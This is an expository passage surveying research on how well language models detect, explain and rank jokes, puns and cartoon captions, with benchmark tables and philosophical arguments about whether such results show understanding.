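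The results don't separate sexual posts from the rest, and many of the disguises were altered spellings or symbols, which have no innocent second reading. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Impromptu Cybercrime Euphemism Detection*, found that existing detectors were ineffective on euphemisms that people make up on the spot. Their own system improved on the previous best by a factor of 76, though mainly because the earlier one had performed so poorly. Sexual innuendo is often improvised too, since a speaker can give almost any noun a second meaning if the listener knows what the conversation is about.

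## Can a program explain a joke and judge how funny it is?

A program that only has to label a sentence as a joke or an innuendo can be right by luck or through a shortcut. *Who's Laughing Now?* (2025), a survey of research on the subject, points out that a program is much less likely to explain a joke coherently by accident. However, people have to grade the explanations, and they often disagree about how funny a joke is.

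### Three tests from a cartoon contest

Each week *The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to write one. Editors pick three finalists, sometimes from thousands of entries, and readers vote for the winner. Hessel, Marasović and colleagues (2022), in *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?*, turned 14 years of these contests into three tests:

- **Matching.** The program picks the caption written for a cartoon from five options. The other four were finalists in other weeks, so they are good captions for different cartoons.
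- **Ranking.** The program picks the better of two captions for the same cartoon. Either the editors or a large crowd of readers had rated one of them highly.
- **Explanation.** The program explains why a caption is funny, and people compare its answer with an explanation written by a person.

One cartoon shows unusually large mugs, and its winning caption is "Can you please pass the cow?" To match the caption to the cartoon, a program has to connect the size of the mugs with how much milk they would need. To rank the caption correctly, it has to prefer it to "Welcome to Insomniacs Anonymous", which also suits the cartoon.

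GPT-3 and GPT-4 worked from written descriptions, which included what was odd about each scene. The human participants saw the cartoons themselves.

| | Matching | Ranking, readers' choice | Ranking, editors' choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Program that saw only the captions | 19.4% | 59.4% | 64.5% |
| Best program at matching from the image | 62.3% | 57.0% | 66.9% |
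| GPT-3, with extra training | 75.1% | 64.8% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4, with five examples | 84.5% | 73.3% | 68.2% |
| People | 94.0% | 83.7% | 64.6% |

Several programs predicted the editors' choices better than the people did, but this is weak evidence that they could judge humour. A program given no information about the cartoons scored 64.5%, almost the same as the people, so the finalists must be partly identifiable from their wording alone. The human figures also come from only three people, two of whom co-wrote the study.

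In the explanation test, three judges compared each human explanation with GPT-4's, and the majority preferred the human one in 68% of cases. When all three preferred the human explanation, GPT-4 had usually misinterpreted the scene. In one cartoon, two cavepeople in a hole look at a caveman in a cave, and the caption is "Personally, I'm not a big fan of modern architecture." GPT-4's explanation treated the hole as the modern architecture.

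These scores are out of date because they come from GPT-4 as it was in May 2023. They are still a useful starting point because later researchers reused the matching and ranking tests.

### Explaining 600 jokes

Cartoon captions are only one kind of humour. Loakman and colleagues collected 150 jokes of each of four types to find out whether the type affects how well a model explains them:

- puns on one word with two meanings, such as "croaked", which can describe a voice or mean "died";
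- puns on two words that sound alike, such as "dyed" and "died";
- popular jokes from the website Reddit that require only general knowledge, such as one about a girlfriend who is like the square root of −100, "a solid 10, but also imaginary";
- popular Reddit jokes about particular people or events, such as one saying that new Teslas lack the new-car smell but "come with an Elon Musk".

Eight models, most of them from 2024, explained every joke in about 100 words. One of the researchers graded all 4,800 explanations from 0 to 5 for accuracy (whether the statements were correct) and from 0 to 5 for completeness (whether the explanation covered everything a reader needed). An explanation that identified the punning word but omitted its two meanings might score 5 for accuracy and 2 for completeness. An explanation counted as good if it scored at least 4 on both. Two students regraded 320 of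 the explanations and agreed with the researcher 80.5% of the time on whether an explanation was good.

No model explained all four types reliably, although GPT-4o did best overall. Nearly all the models did best on puns whose two meanings share a spelling. Puns on similar-sounding words were harder, perhaps because models learn from spelling, and the models often claimed that two words sounded alike when they didn't. The Reddit jokes were harder still. Loakman and colleagues' statistical results imply that the odds of a good explanation were about three times as high for a pun with one spelling as for a topical joke. In general, the models were more likely to leave something out than to get something wrong.

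A topical joke may never mention the fact that makes it funny, whereas a pun contains the word that needs explaining, and a dictionary lists that word's meanings. One joke suggests that the detergent brand Tide could afford to advertise at the Super Bowl because of its success in the teenage snack market. To understand it, a reader has to know that in 2018 teenagers were daring one another to eat the brand's laundry pods. The larger versions of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama all made the connection, but the smaller versions did not. GPT-4o Mini explained the joke by saying that teenagers are messy eaters, which is a sensible guess without knowledge of the craze.

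The models' training data was recent enough to include these events, since the Reddit jokes dated from 2008 to 2019 and every model had data up to at least 2023. Loakman and colleagues suggest that larger models can store more facts that rarely appear in their training data. However, missing knowledge of the news is only part of the problem. The odds of a good explanation were 6% lower for topical jokes than for the other Reddit jokes, so most of the gap was between puns and Reddit jokes of either kind.

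Training a model to reason step by step did not clearly help. Two of the eight models were smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and one of these came last. Yet *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025), which tests how well models explain cartoon captions, reports that models good at science and mathematics also tend to do well on humour, even when their reasoning training covered only technical problems. Both results could be right, because reasoning can help a model connect a caption with details it is given, but can't supply a fact about laundry pods that the model never learned.

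### Training a model to pick the funnier caption

Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, tried to teach models the method that professional caption writers use. Their largest model has 72 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They started from an existing model that can process images and trained it in three stages:

1. The model learned to predict text from caption-writing guides, editors' analyses and discussions among caption writers.
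2. It learned from worked examples, which other language models had written to a template based on expert practice. In one example, a giant amoeba occupies an aeroplane seat. The analysis identifies the amoeba as the odd element, rejects four captions that don't fit, and chooses "I don't care if he's single-celled, he should have bought two seats."
3. It practised choosing captions and received a reward for each answer.

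The reward was:

*R* = λₐ*R*ₐ + λ𝒻*R*𝒻 + *C* × (λₚ*R*ₚ + λₛ*R*ₛ)

*R*ₐ rewards the correct caption and *R*𝒻 the correct layout. *R*ₚ rewards reasoning that mentions the important details of the cartoon, and *R*ₛ rewards reasoning that follows caption writers' guidelines, such as those on wordplay and the position of the punchline. Each λ is a weight. *C* is 1 if the model chose the correct caption and 0 otherwise, so the model gets no extra reward for a good analysis of the wrong caption.

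Vural and colleagues used Hessel and colleagues' matching and ranking tests, plus two harder ranking tests that Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025. The first pairs a caption from the readers' top ten with one ranked around 1,000th. The second pairs a caption ranked in the thirties with one ranked in the low 300s.

| | Matching | Ranking | Top 10 or about 1,000th | 30s or 300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
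| Guessing | 20.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 72-billion model before training | 56.0% | 55.6% | 53.7% | 50.3% |
| 72-billion model after training | 69.3% | 76.1% | 62.6% | 50.9% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 83.3% | 62.9% | 69.1% | 54.6% |
| Non-experts | 53.0% | 65.6% | 54.7% | 52.3% |
| One expert caption writer | 100% | 100% | 60% | 40% |

On the original ranking test, the trained model outscored every other model and beat the non-experts by more than ten points. It was not better at judging captions in general, since o3 was well ahead at matching and also did better on both harder ranking tests. On the closest pairs, the trained model was barely above chance.

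The comparison with people also depends on which people took the test. The non-experts got 53% on matching, whereas Hessel and colleagues' three participants got 94%. Those three also chose the readers' favourites 83.7% of the time, against the trained model's 76.1%, though the two studies may not have used the same pairs.

The title of Zhou and colleagues' paper claims "expert-level humor ranking" after training on a small amount of human preference data. That standard is hard to interpret because the expert scored perfectly on the original tests but agreed with the crowd on only 40% of the closest pairs, which is worse than chance.

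The two humour-specific rewards seem to have helped with ranking but not with matching. On a smaller version of the model, adding them to the rewards for correct answers and layout raised the ranking score from 58.0% to 64.4%, while the matching score fell from 60.7% to 59.7%. The models could also write a fluent analysis of something that wasn't in the picture. One misidentified a Viking as the Grim Reaper, and another described a nonexistent flying pose to support a reference to Superman.

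### Ten cards and one player

In the party game *Cards Against Humanity*, players complete a sentence with the funniest answer card, and many of the cards are deliberately offensive. In the online version, one player chooses from ten cards. In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) gave 4,947 of these online rounds to five language models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. Each model played every round twice, with the cards in a different order.

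The models chose the same card as the human player between 13% and 18% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A much simpler program that ignored the sentence and always chose the card that had been most popular in other rounds was right 19.1% of the time. A more elaborate program that also used the sentence reached only 19.8%.

The simple program had the advantage of data from more than 84,000 rounds of the game, while the language models had none. Its success still shows that no one has managed to predict much of the players' choices from how a card fits the sentence. The models' low scores don't necessarily show that they misjudged the jokes, since another person might not have chosen the player's card either. Fettach and colleagues could not check this, because only one person played each round.

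### How far people agree

Researchers often measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *A Crowd-Annotated Spanish Corpus for Humor Analysis* (2017) reports an alpha of 0.57 for judgements of whether tweets were humorous, but only 0.16 for ratings of how funny they were. People can recognise a joke without enjoying it, so they agree much more about whether something is a joke than about how funny it is.

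People still disagree about which jokes are funnier when they compare two directly. In *HumorRank*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) asked three people to choose the funnier joke in each of 90 pairs written by language models. Alpha, a measure of agreement, ranged from 0.33 to 0.45 between any two people and from 0.43 to 0.46 between each person and a Llama model acting as a judge. The model therefore agreed with each person about as much as the people agreed with one another. But Ajayi and Mitra had first rejected other set-ups in which models favoured longer jokes or jokes from related models, and they concluded that no language model judges humour reliably by default. In a similar test, *HumorGen* (2026) reports that three people agreed on 31.7% of 60 pairs, and that a model matched the human consensus on 58.3%.

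This disagreement limits how well any program can predict one person's choice. If 70% of people prefer joke A to joke B, a program that knows nothing about the individual can't do better than choose A and be right 70% of the time. For a test with many rounds, the limit is:

highest possible accuracy = average over all rounds of the largest *p*ₖ

Here *p*ₖ is the share of people who would choose option *k* in that round. These shares are unknown for the card game, so nobody can say how close 18% is to the limit. The limit is probably not much below 20%, because one program nearly reached it, but it could be far higher.

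An average is easier to predict than an individual's taste. In *We Are Humor Beings* (2015), ten people rated how funny each picture in a set was. When the researchers split the raters into two groups, the groups' average ratings agreed more closely as the groups got larger. According to a standard formula, if the ratings of two individuals have a correlation of *r*, the averages of two groups of *n* people should have a correlation of *nr* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), which rises with *n*. For example, if *r* were 0.2, two groups of ten would have a correlation of about 0.71.

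A test based on the crowd's favourite can therefore give a program an advantage over people. Suppose 70% of readers prefer one caption in each pair. A program that has learned what the majority likes could score 100% without finding anything funny, while readers who choose the caption they find funnier would average 70%. This may partly explain why Vural and colleagues' model did better than the non-experts at ranking, since it had been trained on readers' past preferences.

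It also makes "solving" humour hard to define. *Eggheads at Anthropic Said They Used Claude to "Solve" Humor* (Landymore, 2026) repeats an account that Jacob Coxon, a former employee of the AI company Anthropic, gave to *New York Magazine*. Coxon said that colleagues who had a version of the model Claude trained for humour told him they had solved it, but he disagreed. The article describes no test. Even a good test result would leave open whose taste the model had matched.

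### Predicting a taste and having one

Predicting what a particular person will find funny requires information about that person. Rosenbusch and Visser (2023), in *Humor appreciation can be predicted with machine learning techniques*, had 5,473 people rate ten jokes each. They cite an earlier finding that ratings depended more on the person than on the joke, and most of all on the combination of the two. Knowing someone's age, mood or personality hardly improved the predictions. The program needed the person's earlier ratings or their attitudes to the joke's exact subject, such as how well they knew *Game of Thrones*. A website could use such a program to recommend jokes that each visitor enjoys, but the program would rely on the visitors' tastes and have none of its own.

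In Michael Clark's account of amusement, a sense of humour would involve enjoying an incongruity. None of these tests measures enjoyment; they can only show whether a model's preferences are consistent. In the card game, the models repeated their own choice in 50% to 63% of rounds when the cards were reordered. Guessing would give 10%, but nobody measured the human players' consistency. The models agreed with one another in 21% to 45% of rounds, more often than they agreed with the players.

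Some of this consistency had little to do with the joke. DeepSeek favoured the third card in the list and Grok the last. All five models chose cards about bodily functions more often than people did. These cards made up 21% of people's choices, 24% of GPT-5.2's and 31% to 40% of the other models'. All five also chose cards about politics or identity less often than people did. A simple formula that used only each card's topic and position, and not the sentence it had to complete, predicted 36% of Grok's choices and 17% of GPT-5.2's.

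A person's taste can be consistent and still differ from the crowd's. Vural and colleagues suggest that expert caption writers value originality and craft, while the crowd prefers jokes that more people can appreciate. A caption writer with strong opinions about humour could therefore score lower on a test of popular taste than a program that had learned what readers usually vote for.

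## Does a correct answer about a joke show understanding?

If someone can explain a pun, we expect them to notice when a changed word spoils it. A language model may explain the pun correctly and then explain the spoiled version as if it still worked. Some researchers conclude that models only appear to understand jokes. Whether that conclusion is right depends on why models make these mistakes and what counts as understanding.

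### Puns with a familiar opening

A pun needs a word that suggests a second word or meaning, and a context that supports both. In "I bought a boat because it was for sail", "sail" fits "boat" and sounds like "sale", which fits "bought". *Pun Unintended* (Zangari and Marcuzzo, 2025) tested seven language models from 2024 and early 2025 on puns with this structure.

The researchers first tested whether models could tell puns from ordinary sentences in a standard collection. With its best prompt, GPT-4o reached an F1 score of 93.0%. RoBERTa, a much smaller language model from 2019 that they had trained on part of the collection, scored 92.5%. They then used two newer sets, in which half the items were puns and the other half were the same puns reworded so that the joke no longer worked. RoBERTa's score fell to 64.0% on one set and 65.7% on the other, below the 66.7% that a program would have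 scored on both by answering "pun" every time. GPT-4o's score fell much less, to 86.9% and 83.3%.

RoBERTa scored highly on the standard collection partly because many of the puns in it share stock phrasing. "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest" follows a pattern used in many jokes about old people in various jobs. Zangari and Marcuzzo identified six such patterns, including "Doctor, Doctor" and "I used to … but". Of the 173 items in the standard test that contained one of these patterns, 171 were puns. A program could therefore get nearly all of these items right by recognising the pattern and ignoring the rest of the sentence.

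However, these items made up only 13% of the test. Leaving them out lowered the models' F1 scores by two or three points, so stock phrasing explains little of GPT-4o's 93% score.

To measure the effect of phrasing directly, Zangari and Marcuzzo collected 600 puns that used the six patterns and 600 sentences that used the same patterns without a pun. For example, "I used to be a comedian, but my life became a joke" turned into "I used to be a comedian, but my life became chaotic." GPT-4o's F1 score was only 4.2 points lower than on the standard test with the same prompt, but its accuracy and recall imply that the share of non-puns it mistook for puns rose from about 2% to about 25%. For DeepSeek-R1, that share rose from about 23% to 45%.

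The patterns misled both models, but GPT-4o still correctly classified three out of four pun-free sentences with an opening typical of puns. It could not have done this from the opening alone.

### One changed word

Zangari and Marcuzzo also took 200 puns and ruined each one in four ways by replacing the word that made it work. One of the originals was "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon." Fairy tales often have dragons in them, and "dragon" sounds like "drag on", which is what long stories do. The table shows the four replacements for "dragon", and how often GPT-4o correctly said that a sentence altered in the same way was not a pun:

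| Replacement | What it keeps | Ruined puns that GPT-4o rejected |
|---|---|---|
| "wyvern" | The mythical creature | 37% |
| "prolong" | The idea of going on too long | 59% |
| "brag gone" | Roughly the sound | 33% |
| "tick" | Nothing | 58% |

These results come from GPT-4o's best prompt, which defined a pun, gave six examples and told the model to name the two words behind any pun it found. When Zangari and Marcuzzo asked only for a yes or no, GPT-4o rejected just 9% to 24% of the ruined puns, depending on the type of change. With the best prompt, it also recognised 93% of the original puns and rejected 99% of randomly generated sentences. Most of its mistakes were on sentences that closely resembled puns.

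The models often gave false explanations for their wrong labels. In one explanation, "wyvern" was a play on "wizen", meaning to shrivel, although the words don't sound alike and nothing in the sentence is shrivelling. Five native English speakers checked 80 wrong answers from each of three models. They found that in 66 of GPT-4o's 80, the sentence did not support one of the meanings in the explanation. In 50, the two words were not similar enough to make a pun.

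A model can also label a text correctly but explain it wrongly. When GPT-4o correctly recognised a pun, it named an average of 1.8 of the two relevant words in the standard collection but only 1.5 or 1.6 in the newer sets.

### "What do you call a dog that is incontrovertibly true?"

Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2025) wrote 350 riddles by hand for *What do you call a dog that is incontrovertibly true?*, after discarding 20 that they found already existed online. The answer to each riddle begins with the subject of the question but is an unrelated word, as in the title, where the subject is "dog" and the answer is "dogma". Since the riddles were new, a model could not get them right just by remembering them.

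In one test, models saw five examples and then had to supply the answers to the riddles. In another, they saw complete riddles and had to say whether they understood the joke and explain why. Some of these were nonsense, because the researchers had replaced the subject with a related or unrelated word. If "dog" became "bus", for instance, "dogma" would no longer make sense as the answer. The table shows some of the results:

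| | Supplied the answer | Explained a real riddle | Rejected a nonsense riddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85.7% | 87.9% | 90.9% |
| o3-mini | 93.9% | 78.3% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o | 79.9% | 64.9% | 16.2% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 67.3% | 70.0% | 29.3% |
| Phi-3.5 (3 billion parameters) | 22.4% | 14.9% | 47.7% |

OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, was better than people at supplying answers to the riddles. This is good evidence that it can apply a pattern to new material. But the task is close to solving a crossword clue, because the riddle gives both the definition of the answer and its first few letters. A program could find "dogma" by searching a dictionary for words that begin with "dog", without detecting that a dog can't be a dogma.

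Phi-3.5 rejected more of the nonsense than any other model, but it was also the worst at explaining real riddles. Its response to most of the text was probably that it didn't understand. Scoring well at rejecting bad jokes is therefore no better evidence of understanding than scoring well at accepting good ones, unless the same model does both.

People scored between 86% and 91% on all three tasks, while o3-mini's scores ranged from 5% to 94%. A person who can complete the riddle about the dog can nearly always tell when someone has spoiled it, so a correct completion is a reliable sign that they can do both. But o3-mini can do one without the other, so each ability has to be tested separately.

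### Reading a ruined pun charitably

Zangari and Marcuzzo's subtitle refers to "the illusion of humor understanding". The models' failures have several other possible explanations. The simplest is that a reader may reasonably treat a ruined pun as an attempt at one.

One altered sentence reads, "If a dog was computer literate, would his bark be worse than his octet?" DeepSeek-R1 called this a pun on "octet" and "bite". The judges counted the answer as a mistake because the words don't sound alike. But an octet is a group of eight bits, usually called a byte, and the original joke was clearly about a dog whose bark is worse than his "byte". DeepSeek-R1 seems to have worked out the original pun. GPT-4o did the same with "German sausage jokes are just the sausage" when it supplied "the wurst". A person who recognised the intended joke might also answer "yes" when asked whether the sentence contained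 a pun.

Zangari and Marcuzzo acknowledge that models may be repairing the puns and that some altered sentences may be puns by accident. They asked their judges about accidental puns in a trial, but left out the answers because they were so inconsistent. They report no human scores for the ruined puns, so nobody knows whether people would score 95% or 70% on the sentences where GPT-4o scored 33%.

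This explanation can't account for "wizen", which repairs nothing. It also fits badly with the riddles, because a charitable reader has very little to repair when a riddle about a dog has become one about a bus. People could have been just as charitable, but they rejected 94% of the riddles with a related subject and 87% of those with an unrelated one, while o3-mini rejected 3% and 6%.

### A tendency to agree

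Models may also say "yes" because the question seems to invite it. Ermakova, Kuzmin and Kamps (2026), in *Puns Lost in Translation*, asked Google's Gemini to explain the pun in "I think my learning curve has turned into a circle," and it did. When they asked why the same sentence was not a pun, it explained that too, calling the sentence a metaphor.

The two answers contradict each other only about the label. Both give the sentence's correct meaning, that the speaker expected to make progress and is getting nowhere. The example shows that Gemini's classification depended on the question, but it doesn't show that Gemini misunderstood the remark.

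*A Survey of Pun Generation* (2025) reports that most models are highly sensitive to the slant of the prompt when recognising puns, and that definitions and examples help. A question can also lead people, and *Confirmation, Framing, and Position Biases in LLM Responses* (2026) compares the biases in models' answers with those in human judgement.

*I See What You Did There* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by asking each question in two opposite forms. It used 445 pictures with captions that made a pun, and 890 altered versions that did not. In one picture, two pears hold hands like a couple above the caption "We make a great pear." In the altered version, the fruits are apples and the caption no longer contains a word that sounds like "pair".

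The table shows results for puns on words that sound alike. The third and fourth columns show how often each model correctly identified non-puns when asked whether a text was a pun and whether it was not a pun, respectively. In the last column, the model also had to explain any pun it found.

| Model | Recognised real puns | Rejected non-puns ("Is it a pun?") | Rejected non-puns ("Is it not a pun?") | Rejected non-puns when it had to explain |
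|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 48% | 79% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93% | 38% | 58% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 27% | 41% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 13% | 27% | 35% |

Reversing the question raised the rejection rate by 13 to 20 points. A tendency to agree therefore explains some of the mistakes, but all four models still accepted many non-puns even when agreeing with the question meant rejecting them.

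Asking for an explanation made a much bigger difference. GPT-5.1 rejected 38% of the non-puns when it only had to give a verdict, and 91% when it had to explain. It must have been able to tell that most of these captions didn't work, even though its short answers didn't show it. The extra caution also lowered its recognition of real puns from 93% to 79%. Still, a wrong one-word answer is weak evidence that a model can't tell a pun from a near miss. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results support this conclusion less, since it accepted nearly two-thirds of the non-puns even when it had to explain them.

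### Puns that depend on sound

Language models take in text as chunks of letters, so they have to learn indirectly that "sail" and "sale" sound the same. A model could learn how puns work and still pair the wrong words. Zangari and Marcuzzo suggest this as one cause of the mismatched pairs.

Su, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PunGraph*, tested the idea by giving models a pun and asking for the hidden word. They measured how alike two words sound by writing each one in phonetic symbols:

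similarity = 1 − (smallest number of symbols to add, remove or replace ÷ number of symbols in the longer word)

"Tune" has three sounds and "tuna" has the same three plus one, so their similarity in sound is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Many of the wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, had low similarity to the word in the pun. When the researchers gave the model a list of similar-sounding words from a pronunciation dictionary, its F1 score rose from 37% to 59%. For Llama 4 Maverick, a larger model from Meta, the score rose from 74% to 83%.

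These gains would probably be smaller in ordinary use, where nobody tells a model which answers to reconsider. The program retried only answers that the researchers had already marked wrong. Sound was only part of the problem, since most of Qwen2.5-7B's remaining mistakes came from picking the wrong word from a list that included the right one.

Being able to hear puns did not remove the difficulty for at least one model, which suggests that spelling was not its main obstacle. *Words at Play*, by Su, Zhong and colleagues (2026), describes a test of ten audio models on 4,434 spoken clips. For computer-spoken puns on words that sound similar but not identical, the audio version of GPT-4o found the hidden word 59% of the time. The ordinary version of GPT-4o found it 67% of the time when a separate program first turned the speech into text.

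The spoken test also separates recognising a pun from finding the pun word. GPT-4o's audio version correctly classified 78% of the computer-spoken clips as puns or non-puns, but it named the exact pun word in only 57% of the puns. Telling two other models to concentrate on the second half of the sentence, where most pun words occur, improved their scores for finding the word by about two percentage points, although the advice gave them no information about the jokes themselves.

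### Results for newer models

Most of the models in these tests date from 2024 or early 2025. The picture test compared GPT-4o with GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025. The newer model rejected only slightly more non-puns when it gave just a verdict (38%, up from 33%), but improved more when it had to explain (91%, up from 79%).

In the translation study with Kuzmin, Ermakova and Kamps also asked two newer models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, whether French translations of English puns contained any wordplay. A literal translation usually loses the pun, and the human annotators found wordplay in only 44% of the sample. GPT-5.1 found it in 64% and Gemini 3 Flash in 83%. By the study's counts, GPT-5.1 correctly identified about 55% of the translations that had no wordplay, and Gemini 3 Flash about 25%.

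The researchers suggest that the models may have assumed a translated pun would still be a pun. This can't be the whole explanation, because their prompt for this question included only the French sentence. However, they also told the model that it was an expert in wordplay and asked for a one-word answer, and GPT-5.1 did badly on the pictures under those conditions.

Models from late 2025 therefore still tended to see puns that weren't there. Stronger models have appeared since, but no one seems to have published tests of them on the ruined puns or the nonsense riddles. So far, models have been unreliable at rejecting near misses, especially in short answers. But GPT-5.1 could usually reject a near miss when the task made it look for the two meanings, so the results don't show that the models' correct explanations are an illusion.

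### Does humour need general intelligence?

Researchers and philosophers disagree about what even a perfect score on all these tests would be evidence for.

In 2003 Oliviero Stock and Carlo Strapparava, who worked on programs that invent funny acronyms, described humour as "AI-complete". They meant that modelling it fully would be as hard as the hardest problems in artificial intelligence. The reasoning is that a joke can depend on any fact about the world, so a program that understood every joke would need all the knowledge people have and the ability to reason about it as they do. On this view, success with jokes would be evidence of general intelligence.

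Earlier systems give reason for caution. JAPE wrote passable riddles from a small dictionary, and naive Bayes separated one-liners from headlines almost perfectly by counting words. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, but the computer that beat the world champion in 1997 could do little besides play chess. The claim that humour requires general intelligence is more plausible for jokes in general than for any particular kind. To provide evidence of understanding, a model would have to explain new jokes of many kinds, including topical ones, and recognise when similar sentences aren't funny.

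### Searle and the Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle would not have accepted a correct answer about a joke as evidence of understanding. In 1980 he imagined himself in a room with a rule book written in English, receiving questions in Chinese. He can't read Chinese, but the rules tell him which symbols to send back, and they are so good that people outside take him for a native speaker. Searle argued that he would still understand none of the Chinese, and that a computer running the same rules would understand no more than he did.

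Searle's argument was aimed at programs that used scripts, much like those in Raskin's theory of jokes, to answer questions about stories. For example, if a story said that a man in a restaurant got a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying, a program could infer that he didn't eat it. Searle accepted that a program might answer such questions as well as a person, but he denied that this had anything to do with understanding.

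The best-known reply is that the man is only one part of the room, and the whole system of man, rules and symbols understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head and still not understand a word of Chinese. Critics object that this assumes what he needs to prove, since a system running in his head might understand things that he does not.

Pun tests can't settle this dispute. Searle thought that understanding depended on the causal powers of the brain, and that a machine could understand only if it shared those powers. On his view, a model that rejected every ruined pun would only be following better rules. GPT-4o's failures don't support his view either, because his argument applies equally to a program that makes no mistakes.

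### Form without meaning

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a narrower argument in 2020. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, meaning what speakers use language to achieve:

*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*

Here *E* is the set of expressions, *I* is the set of intents, and *M* is the set of pairs that match an expression with an intent it can convey. Understanding an expression means working out the speaker's intent from it. A program trained only on text is given expressions without the intents, so Bender and Koller argue that it can't learn *M*.

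They illustrate this with a thought experiment in which two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages and starts answering in place of one of them. It does well with small talk. Then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to defend themselves with some sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, so it can't work out a useful answer.

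Because people have written a great deal about bears, language models can now give sensible advice about them. A defender of Bender and Koller's argument can reply that the advice still comes from patterns in text. But Bender and Koller accept that a program could learn meaning if its training data also connected words to something outside language. Many current models also learn from pictures, so the argument no longer rules out, in principle, that they could learn meaning.

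The octopus might well solve the riddle about the dog, since "dogma" depends on spelling and a definition, but it would have more trouble with the truck driver who calls the weather lovely in a blizzard, because his intent depends on a situation that the words don't describe. Bender and Koller's account therefore favours tests in which a model must use something outside the text to work out what a speaker intends. The picture puns are a modest example, because the pears' behaviour helps supply the second meaning.

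### Meaning as a role among concepts

In 2022 Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning. They started from the theory that a concept gets its meaning from how it relates to other concepts. People can understand "unicorn" without meeting one, because they know a unicorn resembles a horse, has a horn and doesn't exist. A model trained on text could learn many of the same relations.

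On this view, knowing that a program only predicts text doesn't settle whether it understands. Piantadosi and Hill say researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. For the joke about fairy tales, they might check whether "dragon" activates states connected both with mythical creatures and with things that go on too long. If the model understands the joke, replacing "dragon" with "wyvern" should weaken only the second connection.

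Zangari and Marcuzzo did something similar but much simpler with RoBERTa, plotting its internal representations of sentences before training it on any puns. Sentences from the standard collection often formed groups with a shared template, such as "Old … never die", while the newer puns were mixed in with their reworded versions. This suggests that RoBERTa represented the phrasing more clearly than the joke. On this theory, comparable evidence for a recent model would reveal more about its understanding than another score for yes-or-no answers.

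Critics can reply that a network of relations might be consistent without referring to anything. Piantadosi and Hill don't deny that reference matters for some concepts, but they reject the claim that meaning always requires it.

### Understanding in degrees

Some philosophers think understanding comes in degrees. Holger Lyre argued in 2024 that a model's words can be connected to their meanings to a greater or lesser degree, and in several ways. The connections may come from the words' roles in the model, from the people whose language it learned, or from causal links to the things the words describe. He concluded that language models already understand language in an elementary sense.

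This fits how people talk about jokes. Someone can see that "dragon" is meant to be funny, find the second meaning only after a hint, or explain the joke at once and suggest a better version. On this view, every well-designed test is relevant, and a mixed result needs no special explanation. For example, o3-mini has much of the ability needed to complete a riddle about a dog, but very little of what it needs to notice that the riddle has stopped making sense.

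Deciding how much each ability should count is difficult. o3-mini could rank above people if the priority is solving new riddles, but would rank near the bottom if it is spotting nonsense. The choice of question also matters, since GPT-5.1 rejected either 38% or 91% of the same non-puns depending on whether it had to explain its answers. A judgement about how much a model understands should therefore name the ability and describe how researchers tested it.
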